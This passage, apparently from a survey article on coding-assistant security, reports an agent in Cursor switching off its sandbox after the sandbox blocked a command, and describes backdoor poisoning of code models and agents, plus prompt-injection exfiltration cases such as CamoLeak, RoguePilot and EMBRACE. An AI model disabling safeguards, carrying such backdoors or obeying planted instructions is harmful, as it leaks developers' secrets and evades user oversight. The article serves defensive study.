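| CodeBreaker (three versions) | 20 | 41–79% | 83–100% | 64–85% |

CodeQL missed half of the files even when they were undisguised, although the Semgrep rule for the same weakness had caught all of them. A scanner's success evidently depends on whether someone has written a rule for the exact pattern. The language model did poorly throughout, but it caught slightly more of CodeBreaker's files when the disguise was heavier, perhaps because programmers ordinarily have no reason to conceal which common library they use. A human reviewer might also notice the concealment.

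### Tracing a bad suggestion to its source

Gao and colleagues assume that some planted files will get past defenses. Once a user reports a malicious suggestion, a vendor can use their system, CodeTracer, to search the fine-tuning data for the examples that caused it.

It first has a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, describe the unsafe behaviour in the reported suggestion and other ways of writing the same thing. It then compares the suggestion with every function in the training files and keeps the 500 most similar files. The comparison model represents what code does as well as how it looks, so renaming a few variables doesn't hide a file. Finally, GPT-4.1 checks each of the 500 files for the same unsafe behaviour.

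Across eight attacks and three weaknesses, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files, while ten other tracing methods missed between 17% and all of them. After the researchers removed the files CodeTracer flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. An investigation took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. In a test of one weakness with eight million clean files, CodeTracer still missed at most 2% of the planted files.

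It also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test. That is a tiny fraction of the 80,000 files, but most tests had only 20 planted files, so more than half of the flagged files were clean. A vendor can delete 72 clean files without harm, but a flag doesn't prove that the person who wrote the file did anything wrong.

The researchers then attacked CodeTracer, assuming an opponent who knew how it worked. In one attack, they padded the malicious functions with irrelevant code to make them look less similar to the reported suggestion, and CodeTracer missed 5% of the planted files. In the other, they added comments telling the language model to ignore the code next to them, and it missed 2%. They tried both attacks on only one weakness, but the second result is still encouraging because that attack is a form of prompt injection and CodeTracer reads a lot of untrusted text.

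CodeTracer needs someone to notice a bad suggestion and report it honestly, and it needs the vendor to have kept its fine-tuning data. Noticing bad suggestions is the hard part, because the best attacks produce code that scanners pass and developers accept. An attacker could also file a false report to get legitimate code removed, so Gao and colleagues recommend that a person check reports. The method assumes that the model was clean before fine-tuning, so it does not cover poison from earlier training.

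### Agents that run the attacker's commands

In agent mode, a poisoned model can issue harmful commands as well as make unsafe suggestions. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) examines an attacker who takes a freely available model, fine-tunes it on poisoned records of an agent's work, and publishes the result as an improved coding model. The attacker controls all of the fine-tuning, so they don't need to get anything past a vendor's filters.

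The researchers used two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and about 2,400 records of correctly solved coding tasks. The trigger was a marker the agent would come across while working, for example in a project file. On reading it, the poisoned model issued a command that deleted the project, leaked the commands its user typed, or opened the machine to remote control. For the last two attacks, the researchers trained the model to then finish the user's task, so the user might see nothing unusual.

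Teaching the model this behaviour took a large amount of poisoned data. Each poisoned record was paired with a harmless version that lacked the trigger, to teach the model when not to act. When poisoned records made up a quarter of the whole training set, the attack succeeded in 84% to 95% of trials on five open-source projects that the model had not trained on. When they made up a sixth, it succeeded in 33% to 63%. In the test of leaked commands, success on these projects fell to zero when there was at most one poisoned record for every ten clean ones. The attack still sometimes worked on tasks like those in the training set, so testing only on such tasks would have overstated the danger of the weaker poisoning.

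The poisoned fine-tuning also made the models worse at programming, which might have put users off. Syros and colleagues repaired part of the damage with a short round of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program scores the results. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the smaller model scored 31.0% before the attack, 24.1% after poisoning and 35.6% after the repair. The attack's success rate rose slightly during the repair, to 96.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real bug reports, the smaller model recovered most of its loss. The larger model stayed below its original score on both benchmarks, mainly because more of its runs hit the time limit. A poisoned model can therefore be better than the original, as the researchers say, but they showed this for only one model on one benchmark.

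The poison also worked in software the attacker had not prepared it for. The training records came from Claude Code running a Qwen model instead of Anthropic's own. In one comparison using the smaller model, the attack succeeded in 97% of trials in Claude Code, 74% in the open-source agent Pi, and 37% in OpenAI's Codex, whose commands have a different format. The researchers could also restrict the attack to a single product, so that the same model was harmless in another. A security team could therefore test a downloaded model in one editor and approve it for another where it is dangerous.

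The attack worked on unfamiliar projects only if the model had learned to mention the trigger in its written reasoning before acting. Without that step, the success rate fell to 1% or less. Defenders who monitored the reasoning of these models could therefore have detected the attack before the model acted. This defense may not last, since Syros and colleagues point to other research in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

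Some attacks that researchers call backdoors do not involve training. For example, *AKRASIA* (Chua, Nambiar and colleagues, 2026) describes one that rewrites the user's prompt on its way to an unaltered model. This attack is closer to the planted instructions described in the previous section.

### Contaminating a public collection

An attacker who publishes a poisoned model reaches only the people who install it. To affect a vendor's own model, the attacker has to poison material that the vendor collects, usually without knowing how the vendor will train on it. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Anthropic researchers, tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They studied pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from text gathered across the web.

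The researchers trained three models from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They either replaced 0.1% of the text with poisoned documents or added that amount to it. Some of the poisoned documents showed conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger. Others described the attacker's rule as if it were a fact about a computer system. The researchers then turned each model into a command-line agent, using only clean data. If the poison worked, the agent would download and run a program from the attacker's server when it encountered the trigger.

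The plain descriptions worked far better than the sample conversations. They led the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, to issue the malicious command for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. The trigger in this test was a kind of folder name that would occur naturally on one company's machines. When the trigger was instead a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant, the descriptions succeeded for only 10.5% of requests. The models almost never issued the command without the trigger.

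A request counted as a success if the command appeared at least once in 32 tries. A model that issued it in only about 8% of independent tries would reach 93% by this measure. The risk of harm can still accumulate over many requests, but for a single request with the trigger it would be much lower than the headline figure.

The results also depended on a large number of poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues generated half a million for their main experiment. When they cut the number to 2,500 and used the rare trigger, the success rate was 1.4%, again with 32 tries. They cite earlier research in which a small and nearly constant number of documents was enough to teach a model simpler behaviours, however large the collection. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) extends that finding to agents. But the number still seems to matter a great deal for a command that has to survive all the later training.

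The percentages in these experiments can't be compared directly because the training sets differ greatly in size. In *Kerkoporta* the attacker needed a quarter of the training set, but that was only about 1,200 records, which one person could generate. The 0.1% in the pretraining experiment was about 100 million tokens. An attacker who publishes a poisoned model also decides how long to train it and can test it before release, while one who contaminates a public collection gets one attempt and can't see the result until the vendor releases a model.

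### Does later training remove the effect?

Vendors train a model in several stages, and Hu and colleagues found that clean data in the later stages did not remove poison from an earlier one. Their 4-billion-parameter model rarely issued the command after pretraining, because it had not yet learned to act as an agent, so a vendor that checked for the behaviour only at that point would have missed it. Clean fine-tuning taught the model to act as an agent, and the success rate rose to 92.0%. It was 91.3% after training on people's preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

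This is probably because clean data seldom contains the trigger, so nothing in it corrects the model's response. Syros and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning left the attack intact, but they ran at most 22 steps, a weak test of a vendor's full training. They cite a stronger test, *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues, in which models that wrote vulnerable code in response to a simple cue kept doing so after safety training.

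However, TrojanPuzzle became less effective as fine-tuning continued, and fine-pruning removed most of the effect from the early GPT-2 model. Neither result is strong evidence about current commercial models. In the pretraining experiment, the attack's success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7%. If that trend continues, frontier models would be more vulnerable. But the largest model in that experiment is far smaller than frontier models, and *Kerkoporta* found no consistent difference between its two model sizes.

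### Who could poison a real assistant

Anyone can publish code on GitHub, but a vendor won't necessarily train on it. Training datasets often favour projects with many stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. In 2020, Schuster and colleagues found that about 600 stars put a Python project among the top 5,000, and that several websites sold stars. Getting poisoned code into the wider web text used for pretraining may be even easier, because a page doesn't have to be popular to be included.

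A planted file also has to survive the vendor's cleaning. In *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, Lee, Tsai and colleagues (2026) argue that the file should still compile and work as before, or automatic checks may reject it. Schuster and colleagues required only correct syntax, since a vendor can't realistically test whether millions of files do what they should. Removing duplicates would probably weaken some of the published attacks. Aghakhani and colleagues, for instance, made 16 identical copies of each planted file for their Covert attack, though a real attacker could write more varied ones.

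Each additional poisoned file takes more effort and increases the attacker's risk of discovery, so Lee and colleagues studied which examples are worth poisoning. They worked with models that detect defects, recognise duplicated code or repair bugs, so their results do not transfer directly to autocomplete. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, one attack on defect detection succeeded 70.7% of the time when they chose the examples carefully. An unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's preferred answer about 57% of the time, so the poisoning added 14 points. Poisoning randomly chosen examples added only 3.9 points.

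*Malice in Agentland* describes another way to poison a model. Companies record agents at work and train new models on the recordings, so an attacker who plants material where those agents operate could influence the next model without contributing to any public collection of code. As agents produce more of the data that vendors train on, this may become easier than getting a GitHub project noticed.

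None of these studies, the latest from November 2026, reports a confirmed case of someone poisoning a commercial coding assistant. The researchers attacked only models they had trained themselves. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can't inspect a vendor's training data and a poisoned suggestion can look like an honest mistake. But the experiments do suggest that unfamiliar downloaded models are currently a greater risk than major vendors' models. To poison a major vendor's model, an attacker has to get enough material through filters and training stages they can't see. If a developer downloads an unfamiliar model and lets it run commands, the attacker already has everything that *Kerkoporta* requires except the trigger.

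## Private code leaked through chat

An attacker can get an AI coding assistant to give away private code without poisoning its model, by putting a few sentences where the assistant will read them. In June 2025 Omer Mayraz, a researcher at Legit Security, discovered that GitHub Copilot Chat would search a developer's private projects on a stranger's instructions and pass on what it found. Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, in which he describes the flaw, rates its severity at 9.6 out of 10.

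### CamoLeak

The attack took place on GitHub's website, where Copilot Chat answers questions about the page a developer has open. When a developer asks Copilot to explain a change that a stranger has proposed to their project, Copilot reads the description that came with the proposal. Mayraz wrote a description that included instructions to Copilot that people could not see. The usual notification GitHub sent to the project's owner didn't show the hidden text either. The instructions also worked when Mayraz opened the page from another account, so the attack could reach anyone who asked Copilot about the proposal.

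This was an indirect prompt injection, and by itself it could only change Copilot's answers. Mayraz used it, for example, to make Copilot recommend a malicious package to another user. It became a way to steal code because Copilot has the same permissions as the person using it. Developers want Copilot to be able to open their employer's private repositories, but it could not distinguish their requests to do so from someone else's.

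The stolen text still had to reach the attacker, who can't see the victim's chat. In an early version of the attack, Copilot's answer included a link that would send the data to the attacker's server if the victim clicked it. Mayraz wanted a version that needed no click, so he turned to images, which a browser fetches automatically from whatever server holds them.

GitHub had prepared for this by allowing the browser to load images on its website only from GitHub's own domains. A GitHub server called Camo fetches images from elsewhere, but only if the address carries GitHub's signature. This should have stopped the attack, because Copilot cannot sign a new address for data it has just read. But Mayraz found a way to send the data using only addresses that GitHub had already signed. The images were invisible in the chat.

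He demonstrated two thefts. In the first, Copilot sent out a private project's description of a vulnerability that its developers had not yet fixed. In the second, it searched the victim's entire codebase for an access key to Amazon's cloud service and sent out the result. Both could do more damage than leaking ordinary code, because an attacker could use the vulnerability against the project's users and the key against the victim's cloud account.

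According to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Copilot Chat Flaw Leaked Data From Private Repositories*, GitHub told Mayraz on 14 August 2025 that it had fixed the problem. Legit Security published the details in October. Neither SecurityWeek nor Legit Security reports any theft from a real victim. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents classes the flaw as an incident. Its entry, *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025), refers to "actual data exfiltration", but the attacks it describes were proofs of concept.

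### Why the fix was only partial

CamoLeak needed text from an outsider, access to private data, and a channel for sending data out. Security researchers often call this combination the *lethal trifecta*. A vendor can prevent the theft by removing any one of the three. Without the outsider's text, only the developer instructs the assistant. If the assistant has no access to private data, there is nothing worth stealing, and if it has no outgoing channel, it can read a key but cannot send it to anyone.

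The outgoing channel was the one GitHub could remove with the least loss to users. Developers want Copilot to read what other people have written in proposed changes and to know their private code, but hardly anyone needs images in its answers. GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat completely, which closed the channel that Mayraz had used.

With images turned off, hidden text could still reach the model and be taken for an instruction. The change also doesn't stop a malicious package recommendation, which is only text, or the early version of the attack, in which the victim clicked a link. Legit Security does not say whether GitHub changed how Copilot handles links.

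GitHub could also have limited Copilot's access to private repositories. A developer who asks about one proposed change rarely needs the assistant to search every other repository they can open. This limit would make Copilot less useful for questions that span several projects, but it would reduce what an attacker could take through any channel, including undiscovered ones.

Later reports suggest that the confusion between data and instructions persisted. In April 2026 the Croatian website anim.hr (2026) reported that the researcher Aonan Guan had manipulated three coding agents through text on GitHub. One was GitHub's Copilot agent, which followed instructions hidden in a bug report. The others came from Anthropic and Google. All three companies paid Guan a reward, between $100 and $1,337, but none published a warning, so users of older versions had no way of knowing that they were vulnerable.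 Guan blamed the design of these agents, which keep powerful tools and secret keys in the same environment that processes strangers' text.

Other vendors besides GitHub also had this problem in 2025. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) followed a project by the independent researcher Johann Rehberger, who published one report on AI security flaws every day in August. By the middle of the month, Rehberger had described prompt injection problems in Codex, Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules and several other tools.

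### File and web tools in VS Code

On GitHub's website, the data left through the victim's browser when it displayed Copilot's answer. An agent in a code editor has tools that can contact outside servers directly. In 2025 a GitHub researcher searched the chat extension for Visual Studio Code for ways to make the agent do something harmful without asking the user first.

The researcher put instructions in a bug report and then asked Copilot about the report. The agent, running GPT-4o, used one tool to read the user's GitHub token from a file on the computer and another to send the token to an outside server by opening a web address that contained it. It never asked for approval. The planted text also specified a reassuring final reply, so the user would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

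These instructions were in plain view, unlike the ones in CamoLeak. A project's owner is less likely to notice and delete hidden instructions, but the attack also works when they are visible.

The agent could read files freely, but it needed approval to open a web page unless the site was on a trusted list, which included Microsoft's and GitHub's own domains. The editor checked addresses against the list carelessly and accepted one that belonged to the researcher. The researcher later found that the editor's simple browser, which was meant for previewing websites on the developer's own machine, also opened outside websites without asking for approval.

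GitHub and the VS Code team changed both tools so that they ask before opening any new address. They also worked on requiring approval when the agent reads or writes files outside the project, which limits its access to private data as well as its means of sending data out. GitHub had removed images from chat, but it could not do the same with web access because developers want agents to look things up. Data can therefore still leak through the web tools, and the developer has to decide whether each new address is safe.

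Models often ignored the planted instructions at first, so the researcher had to reword them. Of the models that the researcher misled, Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the most resistant. VS Code set the models' *temperature*, which controls the randomness of their answers, to zero, so a wording that worked once tended to keep working. Developers like this consistency, but it also lets attackers test an injection on their own machine and expect much the same result on someone else's.

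GitHub's researcher found these flaws in an internal assessment, and GitHub reports no theft from users. Similar flaws have continued to appear. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66389* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, describes a version of Copilot whose web-page tool could read files outside the project without approval. Restricting only the file-reading tool would therefore not have protected those files. The entry rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity and notes that data could leak if someone combined the flaw with a prompt injection.

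STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2026) describes another flaw, which Microsoft fixed in June 2026. An unsafe default setting could let an outsider obtain information over a network if the victim first took some action. Microsoft listed the flaw as not exploited and judged exploitation less likely.

### RoguePilot

In all of these tests, the developer asked the assistant about the contaminated page. Orca Security found a case in GitHub Codespaces where the developer didn't have to ask. Codespaces gives developers a ready-made cloud workspace that they can open from a bug report. When they did, Copilot automatically received the text of the report as its first prompt. Orca calls this *passive prompt injection* and named the attack RoguePilot. Orca published the findings in February 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's *A New Class of Developer Tool Exploitation*.

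The researchers wanted a token that GitHub creates for each workspace, which usually lets its holder read and change the project. The token was stored outside the project's folder, and a safeguard confined Copilot to that folder. To get around this, Orca prepared a proposed change containing a shortcut to the token's file. Instructions in the bug report led Copilot to load the proposed change. The safeguard treated the shortcut as a file inside the project and did not check where it led, so Copilot could read the token.

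The token then left through an editor feature unrelated to AI. For some file types, the editor automatically downloads a description of the expected format from the web. Orca's instructions had Copilot create such a file, and the download request carried the token to an outside server. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Issues Abused in Copilot Attack Leading to Repository Takeover* reports that none of this required the developer's approval.

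As in other injection attacks, each action looked like ordinary work, since bug reports often refer to a proposed fix and agents routinely create files. A monitor that judged each action separately could easily have approved them all.

The RoguePilot token normally covers only one repository, while CamoLeak could copy data from any private repository the victim could open. But the token also let its holder change the code, which CamoLeak could not do. An attacker could use it to take over the repository and insert a backdoor directly, without needing an assistant to write one.

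The automatic downloads were also a known way to leak data. Orca's researcher had used them in earlier joint research on Cursor, and Cursor responded by switching them off by default. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* covers research that found the same behaviour in Visual Studio Code, JetBrains editors and the Zed editor. Codespaces still had the downloads switched on by default when Orca tested it. Editors gained such features when only a person could create the files that trigger them, so vendors now have to reconsider each one in case an agent can trigger it.

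Orca advises vendors to do this and to treat all text in bug reports and proposed changes as untrusted. It also advises them to stop feeding that text to agents automatically and to prevent agents from following shortcuts out of the project. It recommends tokens that have fewer permissions and expire sooner, to limit what an attacker can do with a stolen one. GitHub responded promptly and fixed the flaw, but Orca does not say which of these measures GitHub adopted. Orca's report covers only its own demonstration, and neither it nor SecurityWeek mentions a real victim.

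### EMBRACE

Many assistants now have a built-in web browser, which the agent uses to preview a website it is building or to read documentation. On 29 October 2026 the company Forever Security published flaws in the built-in browsers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex, Visual Studio Code and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. It named the pattern EMBRACE, for an embedded browser that people trust like a real one.

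An ordinary browser treats every page as potentially hostile. It prevents pages from running commands on the computer, prevents pages stored on the computer from reading the user's other files, and prevents pages from controlling what the address bar shows. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the vendors had loosened restrictions in their browsers so that the AI could preview local projects and read what was in a tab. In each product, one of the three protections failed. In January, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) had described a similar problem in browsers with built-in AI agents. The company's attacks on those browsers, which included leaks from one website to another, resembled attacks that web developers had spent years learning to block.

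The most serious EMBRACE flaw for private data affected Codex, Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop. Forever Security prepared a project that looked like a dull financial report, with a README of setup instructions. When a developer asks the assistant to follow the README, the assistant offers a link to a page inside the project. If the developer clicks it, the page can read files anywhere on the computer and send them to an outside server without any visible sign. On the researchers' own machine, the page collected keys for logging in to other computers, tokens for publishing packages, and the kind of settings files where developers often keep passwords.

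Visual Studio Code and Claude Desktop restricted such a page to the project's folder, but the restriction did not cover everything the page could start. Codex had no folder restriction.

The language model does much less here than in CamoLeak or RoguePilot. It follows a README because the user asked it to, and it offers a link. Code on the linked page then finds the files and sends them out. Training a model to resist injected instructions would therefore do little to prevent the theft, which depends on the browser's access to the disk. The assistant mainly makes the link look trustworthy, since developers are more likely to click a link from their own tool than one from a stranger.

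The other two flaws could also expose private data, though less directly. In Copilot, a page could make the address bar show the address of GitHub's login page while the browser displayed the attacker's page, so a developer might type in a password. The agent received the same false address. In Cursor, a web page could prepare a command for the agent, and the developer only had to press Enter once to approve it. The researchers used this flaw to open the calculator, but an attacker could have started any program with the developer's full privileges, including one that copies files.

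In the Cursor test, the sandbox, a restricted environment for running commands, blocked the command. The agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. It had apparently treated the safeguard as a technical obstacle to finishing its task. The result varied with the model the agent used, and the accounts of the research include no success rates.

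The vendors responded very differently. Cornelißen (2026), in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, and Spcnet.it's *EMBRACE* (2026) list what each had done by the end of October:

| Product | What a malicious page could do | Researchers reported it | Vendor's response by 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Read any file | 27 July | No reply to the researchers and no fix; OpenAI told The Register it was working on one |
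| Visual Studio Code | Read any file | 10 September | Microsoft rejected the report; no fix |
| Claude Desktop | Read any file | 23 July | Anthropic rejected the report, then accepted one from another company; no confirmed fix |
| Cursor | Run a program | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October, with no reply to the researchers |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address | After GitHub's fix | Fixed on 13 October |

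Microsoft and Anthropic rejected the reports because their products ask developers whether they trust a project before working on it. Gal Weizman, who led the research, told Zorz that this question "provides zero protection to the user", because an assistant is unusable in an untrusted project and so everyone says yes. The vendors have a point, since developers often run the code of projects they trust anyway, and that code can read files too. But both companies also tried to confine local pages to the project's folder, which would make little sense if trusting a project meant giving it access to the whole disk. Anthropic was also inconsistent, turning down Forever Security's report of 23 July but accepting an equivalent one that Noma Security filed a day later.

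Cornelißen notes that Forever Security sells software for monitoring AI agents, so its report is also advertising. The same is true of the reports from Legit Security and Orca, which also sell security products. This is a reason for caution about how the three companies describe the danger, but GitHub fixed the flaws that Legit Security and Orca reported, and Forever Security documented its technical findings in detail. No account of EMBRACE reports that anyone used the flaws against a real victim.

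Until Codex and Visual Studio Code are fixed, Cornelißen advises developers not to open local pages from unfamiliar projects in the built-in browser, especially when the agent offers the link. An ordinary browser restricts such pages much more. Cornelißen also recommends protecting login keys with a passphrase and keeping tokens in a password manager instead of in plain text on disk. A malicious page might still read the developer's files, but they would contain fewer usable secrets.

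## Secrets leaked without an injected instruction

The thefts in the previous section all depended on something an outsider had prepared, such as a hidden instruction or a malicious page, but coding assistants also leak secrets without any such preparation. A completion model can reproduce an email address or password from its training data, and an agent can save a developer's password in a file that the developer later publishes.

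Only some of these leaks involve misuse. Deliberately extracting personal data from a completion model is misuse, and so is an outsider collecting published passwords to break into accounts. A developer who publishes a settings file without knowing what it contains leaks its secrets by accident.

### Strings memorised in training

Sometimes a language model's best prediction is an exact copy of something in its training data. Researchers call this *memorisation*. Cheng and colleagues cite an early demonstration from 2021, in which Carlini and colleagues recovered about 600 memorised passages from GPT-2. Carlini's group later found that larger models memorise more, that models are more likely to memorise text they see repeatedly, and that models are more likely to reproduce the rest of a passage when the prompt contains a longer part of it.

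Autocomplete can easily leak secrets because the model continues a file, and a developer's unfinished file often resembles one in the training data. If that file had a key at the same point, the model may suggest the key. Public code contains many keys. GitHub counted more than 39 million secrets leaked across its platform in 2024.

But a model can also invent a string that looks like a real key or address, so anyone studying memorisation has to check the output against known data. Cheng and colleagues chose GitHub users' personal details, which they could look up. They had Copilot fill in usernames in unfinished code, followed by each user's email address and location, and compared the answers with real profiles through GitHub's public API.

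| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Usernames Copilot produced | 2,704 |
| Usernames of real accounts | 2,173 |
| Real accounts that listed an email address | 712 |
| Email addresses Copilot got exactly right | 54 |
| Real accounts that listed a location | 1,109 |
| Locations Copilot got exactly right | 100 |
| Locations Copilot got partly right | 214 |

Copilot therefore gave the correct email address for 7.6% of the accounts that listed one, and a full or partial match for 28.3% of the listed locations. In a partial match, either Copilot's answer or the listed location contained the text of the other, as "Lyon, France" contains "France".

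The email addresses are better evidence of memorisation than the locations. A model could guess many of the locations, because a username often hints at a nationality and naming the right country can be enough for a partial match. Some email addresses are guessable too, if they consist of the username and a popular mail service. The comparison shows whether an answer was correct, but not whether the model recalled or guessed it. The paper's abstract calls the locations "physical addresses", which sounds more private than, for example, a city listed on a public profile.

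The check could also confirm only details that were still public. Anyone could have looked up the 54 addresses on GitHub, so Copilot revealed little that was secret. Leaking an address that a user had since deleted would have been more serious, but the check would have counted it as a failure.

Memorised passwords and keys could do more harm. In *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2024), which Cheng and colleagues cite, Huang, Li and colleagues removed credentials from GitHub files and asked completion tools, including Copilot, to fill the gaps. They discarded suggestions in the wrong format and tried out some of the others, and two of those they tried worked. They tested only strings that gave access to nothing sensitive, because logging in with a stranger's password would itself be a break-in.

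Gus writes in *AI Agents Don't Understand Secrets. That's Your Problem* that Copilot generated an average of 3.0 valid secrets per prompt across 8,127 suggestions. Those numbers match the experiment by Huang and colleagues, which counted a string as "valid" if it had the right format, whether or not it worked as a credential.

### Filters and newer models

Vendors can block some memorised strings from appearing in a model's output. Cheng and colleagues worked out that the version of Copilot they tested in 2024 blocked output containing "@" and ".", as email addresses do. They found this rule easy to get around. GitHub's proxy has a broader filter, which also covers passwords written into code.

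A filter of this kind has to recognise a secret by its form. Keys for large online services are easy to recognise because many consist of a fixed prefix followed by a long random string, but a password made of ordinary words looks like any other text. Autocomplete also has to respond quickly, which leaves the filter very little time. Cheng and colleagues suggest sorting requests by risk first and running the slower checks only on the output of the riskier ones.

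The Copilot they tested used a version of Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. GitHub has since trained a specialised completion model, so their counts are out of date. It is hard to say whether a newer model would do better or worse, because larger models tend to memorise more, but a vendor can reduce the problem by removing duplicates and recognisable secrets from the training data.

### Passwords saved with Claude Code's permissions

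An agent can leak secrets it hasn't memorised, because it handles its user's own. Claude Code normally asks before it runs a command on the developer's machine. If the developer answers "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule in a settings file in the project's folder and runs the command without asking in future. According to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026), the rule is sometimes a general pattern, but often it is the full text of the command.

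Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, gives an everyday example. A developer asks Claude Code to look something up in a test database. The command needs a password, so Claude Code copies it into the command from the project's configuration. When the developer clicks "don't ask again", Claude Code saves the password in plain text in the settings file.

Research published in November 2026 by Apiiro, a software security company, compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code saved complete approved commands in a project file by default. Apiiro saw the same behaviour with two recent models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so the cause is the software around the model. Secrets also accumulate as people approve more commands. One in ten settings files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes.

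Anthropic intended the settings file to stay on the developer's computer. Most developers use a program called git to record versions of a project and upload them to GitHub, and git skips any file on its ignore lists. When Claude Code first writes the settings file inside a git project, it adds the file to the developer's personal ignore list on that machine rather than to the project's own list, which is included in every copy of the project. The protection is missing when somebody works on the project from another computer, and it may be missing when a folder becomes a git project only after Claude Code has created the file. It also has no effect once someone has committed the file, meaning recorded it in the project's history. Git then keeps tracking the file, and each new permission can go into the next upload without warning.

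Claude Code sometimes commits the file too. Apiiro traced the history of 1,105 affected projects and found that in 539 of them, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file. Apiiro infers that Claude often commits the file itself, though the developer may have asked it to commit everything. Cornelißen adds that Claude Code's built-in instructions for commits warn it about two other kinds of file that often hold passwords, but not about its own settings file.

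### How Apiiro counted

*「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (IT Post, 2026), which is in Japanese, gives the most detailed description of the method. From 1 to 3 November, Apiiro searched public code on GitHub and found 104,185 copies of the local settings file. About 1.1% of them contained at least one secret. Apiiro also looked at older versions of the file, a second settings file that teams share on purpose, and agent conversations that developers had stored in their projects.

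| Where Apiiro looked | Secrets found |
|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 1,379, in 1,122 files |
| Older versions of that file | 734 more |
| Shared settings files, stored conversations and similar places | 426 more |
| Total | 2,539, in 1,994 projects |

InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the local files, but 1,122 is the number of files.

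Apiiro counted a string as a real secret if it matched the format of a known provider's keys, or if it was a password or token that appeared with the address of a publicly reachable server. In the current local files, 636 secrets met the first test and 743 the second. Apiiro did not try any of them, and some may have expired, so the count is probably higher than the number of working secrets. It may also be too low, because it leaves out passwords in unusual formats that had no server address beside them. One organisation that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had been live.

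Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) lists 379 database passwords, the largest group, along with 43 logins for public servers and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud service. The most serious cases included a database company's own administrator key and the owner's password for a database of medical records. Half of the traced projects had exposed a secret for at least 217 days.

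Apiiro sells security products, as IT Post points out, and benefits when this problem looks large. But it published its definition of a secret and reported how few of the files contained one, which makes its count easier to judge than many vendors' figures.

### Anthropic's reply

Users had reported the behaviour long before Apiiro did. According to Slashdot, they filed the first bug report on 11 August 2025. An automated program closed it the following January, after 60 days without activity. Users filed three more, and Anthropic answered none of them.

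Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, responded on the forum Hacker News on 7 November 2026 that Claude Code had not removed secrets from saved commands in the past, and that the team was looking into how to prevent the leaks. Cherny also argued that the file is meant to stay local and that Claude Code tells git to ignore it, "so in this case the files were manually created and checked in".

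Apiiro's findings don't support that conclusion. Claude Code can create the file on one computer, where git ignores it, and a developer can later upload it from another computer where git doesn't. Many of the commits also listed Claude as co-author. Cherny is right that a developer who never uploads the file avoids this leak, but one who doesn't know that it contains passwords has little reason to check.

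Cherny recommended auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts requests into categories) decides on routine commands, so developers don't have to maintain a list of rules. A reader replied that auto mode can still ask about a sensitive command and save the answer. Cherny called this a "good catch". The team planned to try making auto mode notice such cases and building basic secret scanning into Claude Code. Cherny gave no date for either.

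### Packages and rules files

The same settings file has reached npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers download packages. Kirill Efimov noticed it there first. *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* describes the scanner that the security company Lakera then built to measure the problem. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages and found the file in 428. In 33 of those, or about one in 13, the file contained live credentials. That is roughly seven times the share Apiiro found on GitHub, but the two companies searched different collections and may have defined a secret differently.

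ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026) warned in February that secrets were also accumulating in the configuration folders of several other assistants, including Cursor and Continue, and that developers were then uploading them to GitHub. Radware's *The New .env* reports live keys in rules files. Radware repeatedly saw a note that explained how to fix an "API key invalid" error and marked a placeholder as the cause. A developer, or an agent documenting its own fix, can easily put the real key in such a note. The key then stays in the project and enters the model's context in every session.

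Some vendors have tried to measure whether people who use assistants leak more secrets. GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) found that developers who let Claude Code co-author their commits leaked secrets at twice the baseline rate. Gus quotes an earlier GitGuardian comparison, in which projects with Copilot active had a leak rate of 6.4%, against 4.6% overall. Neither comparison shows that the assistant caused the difference. People who use assistants may write more code, or build more software that needs keys to connect to paid online services. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding secrets, attributes the Claude Code result partly to human behaviour.

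### From accident to misuse

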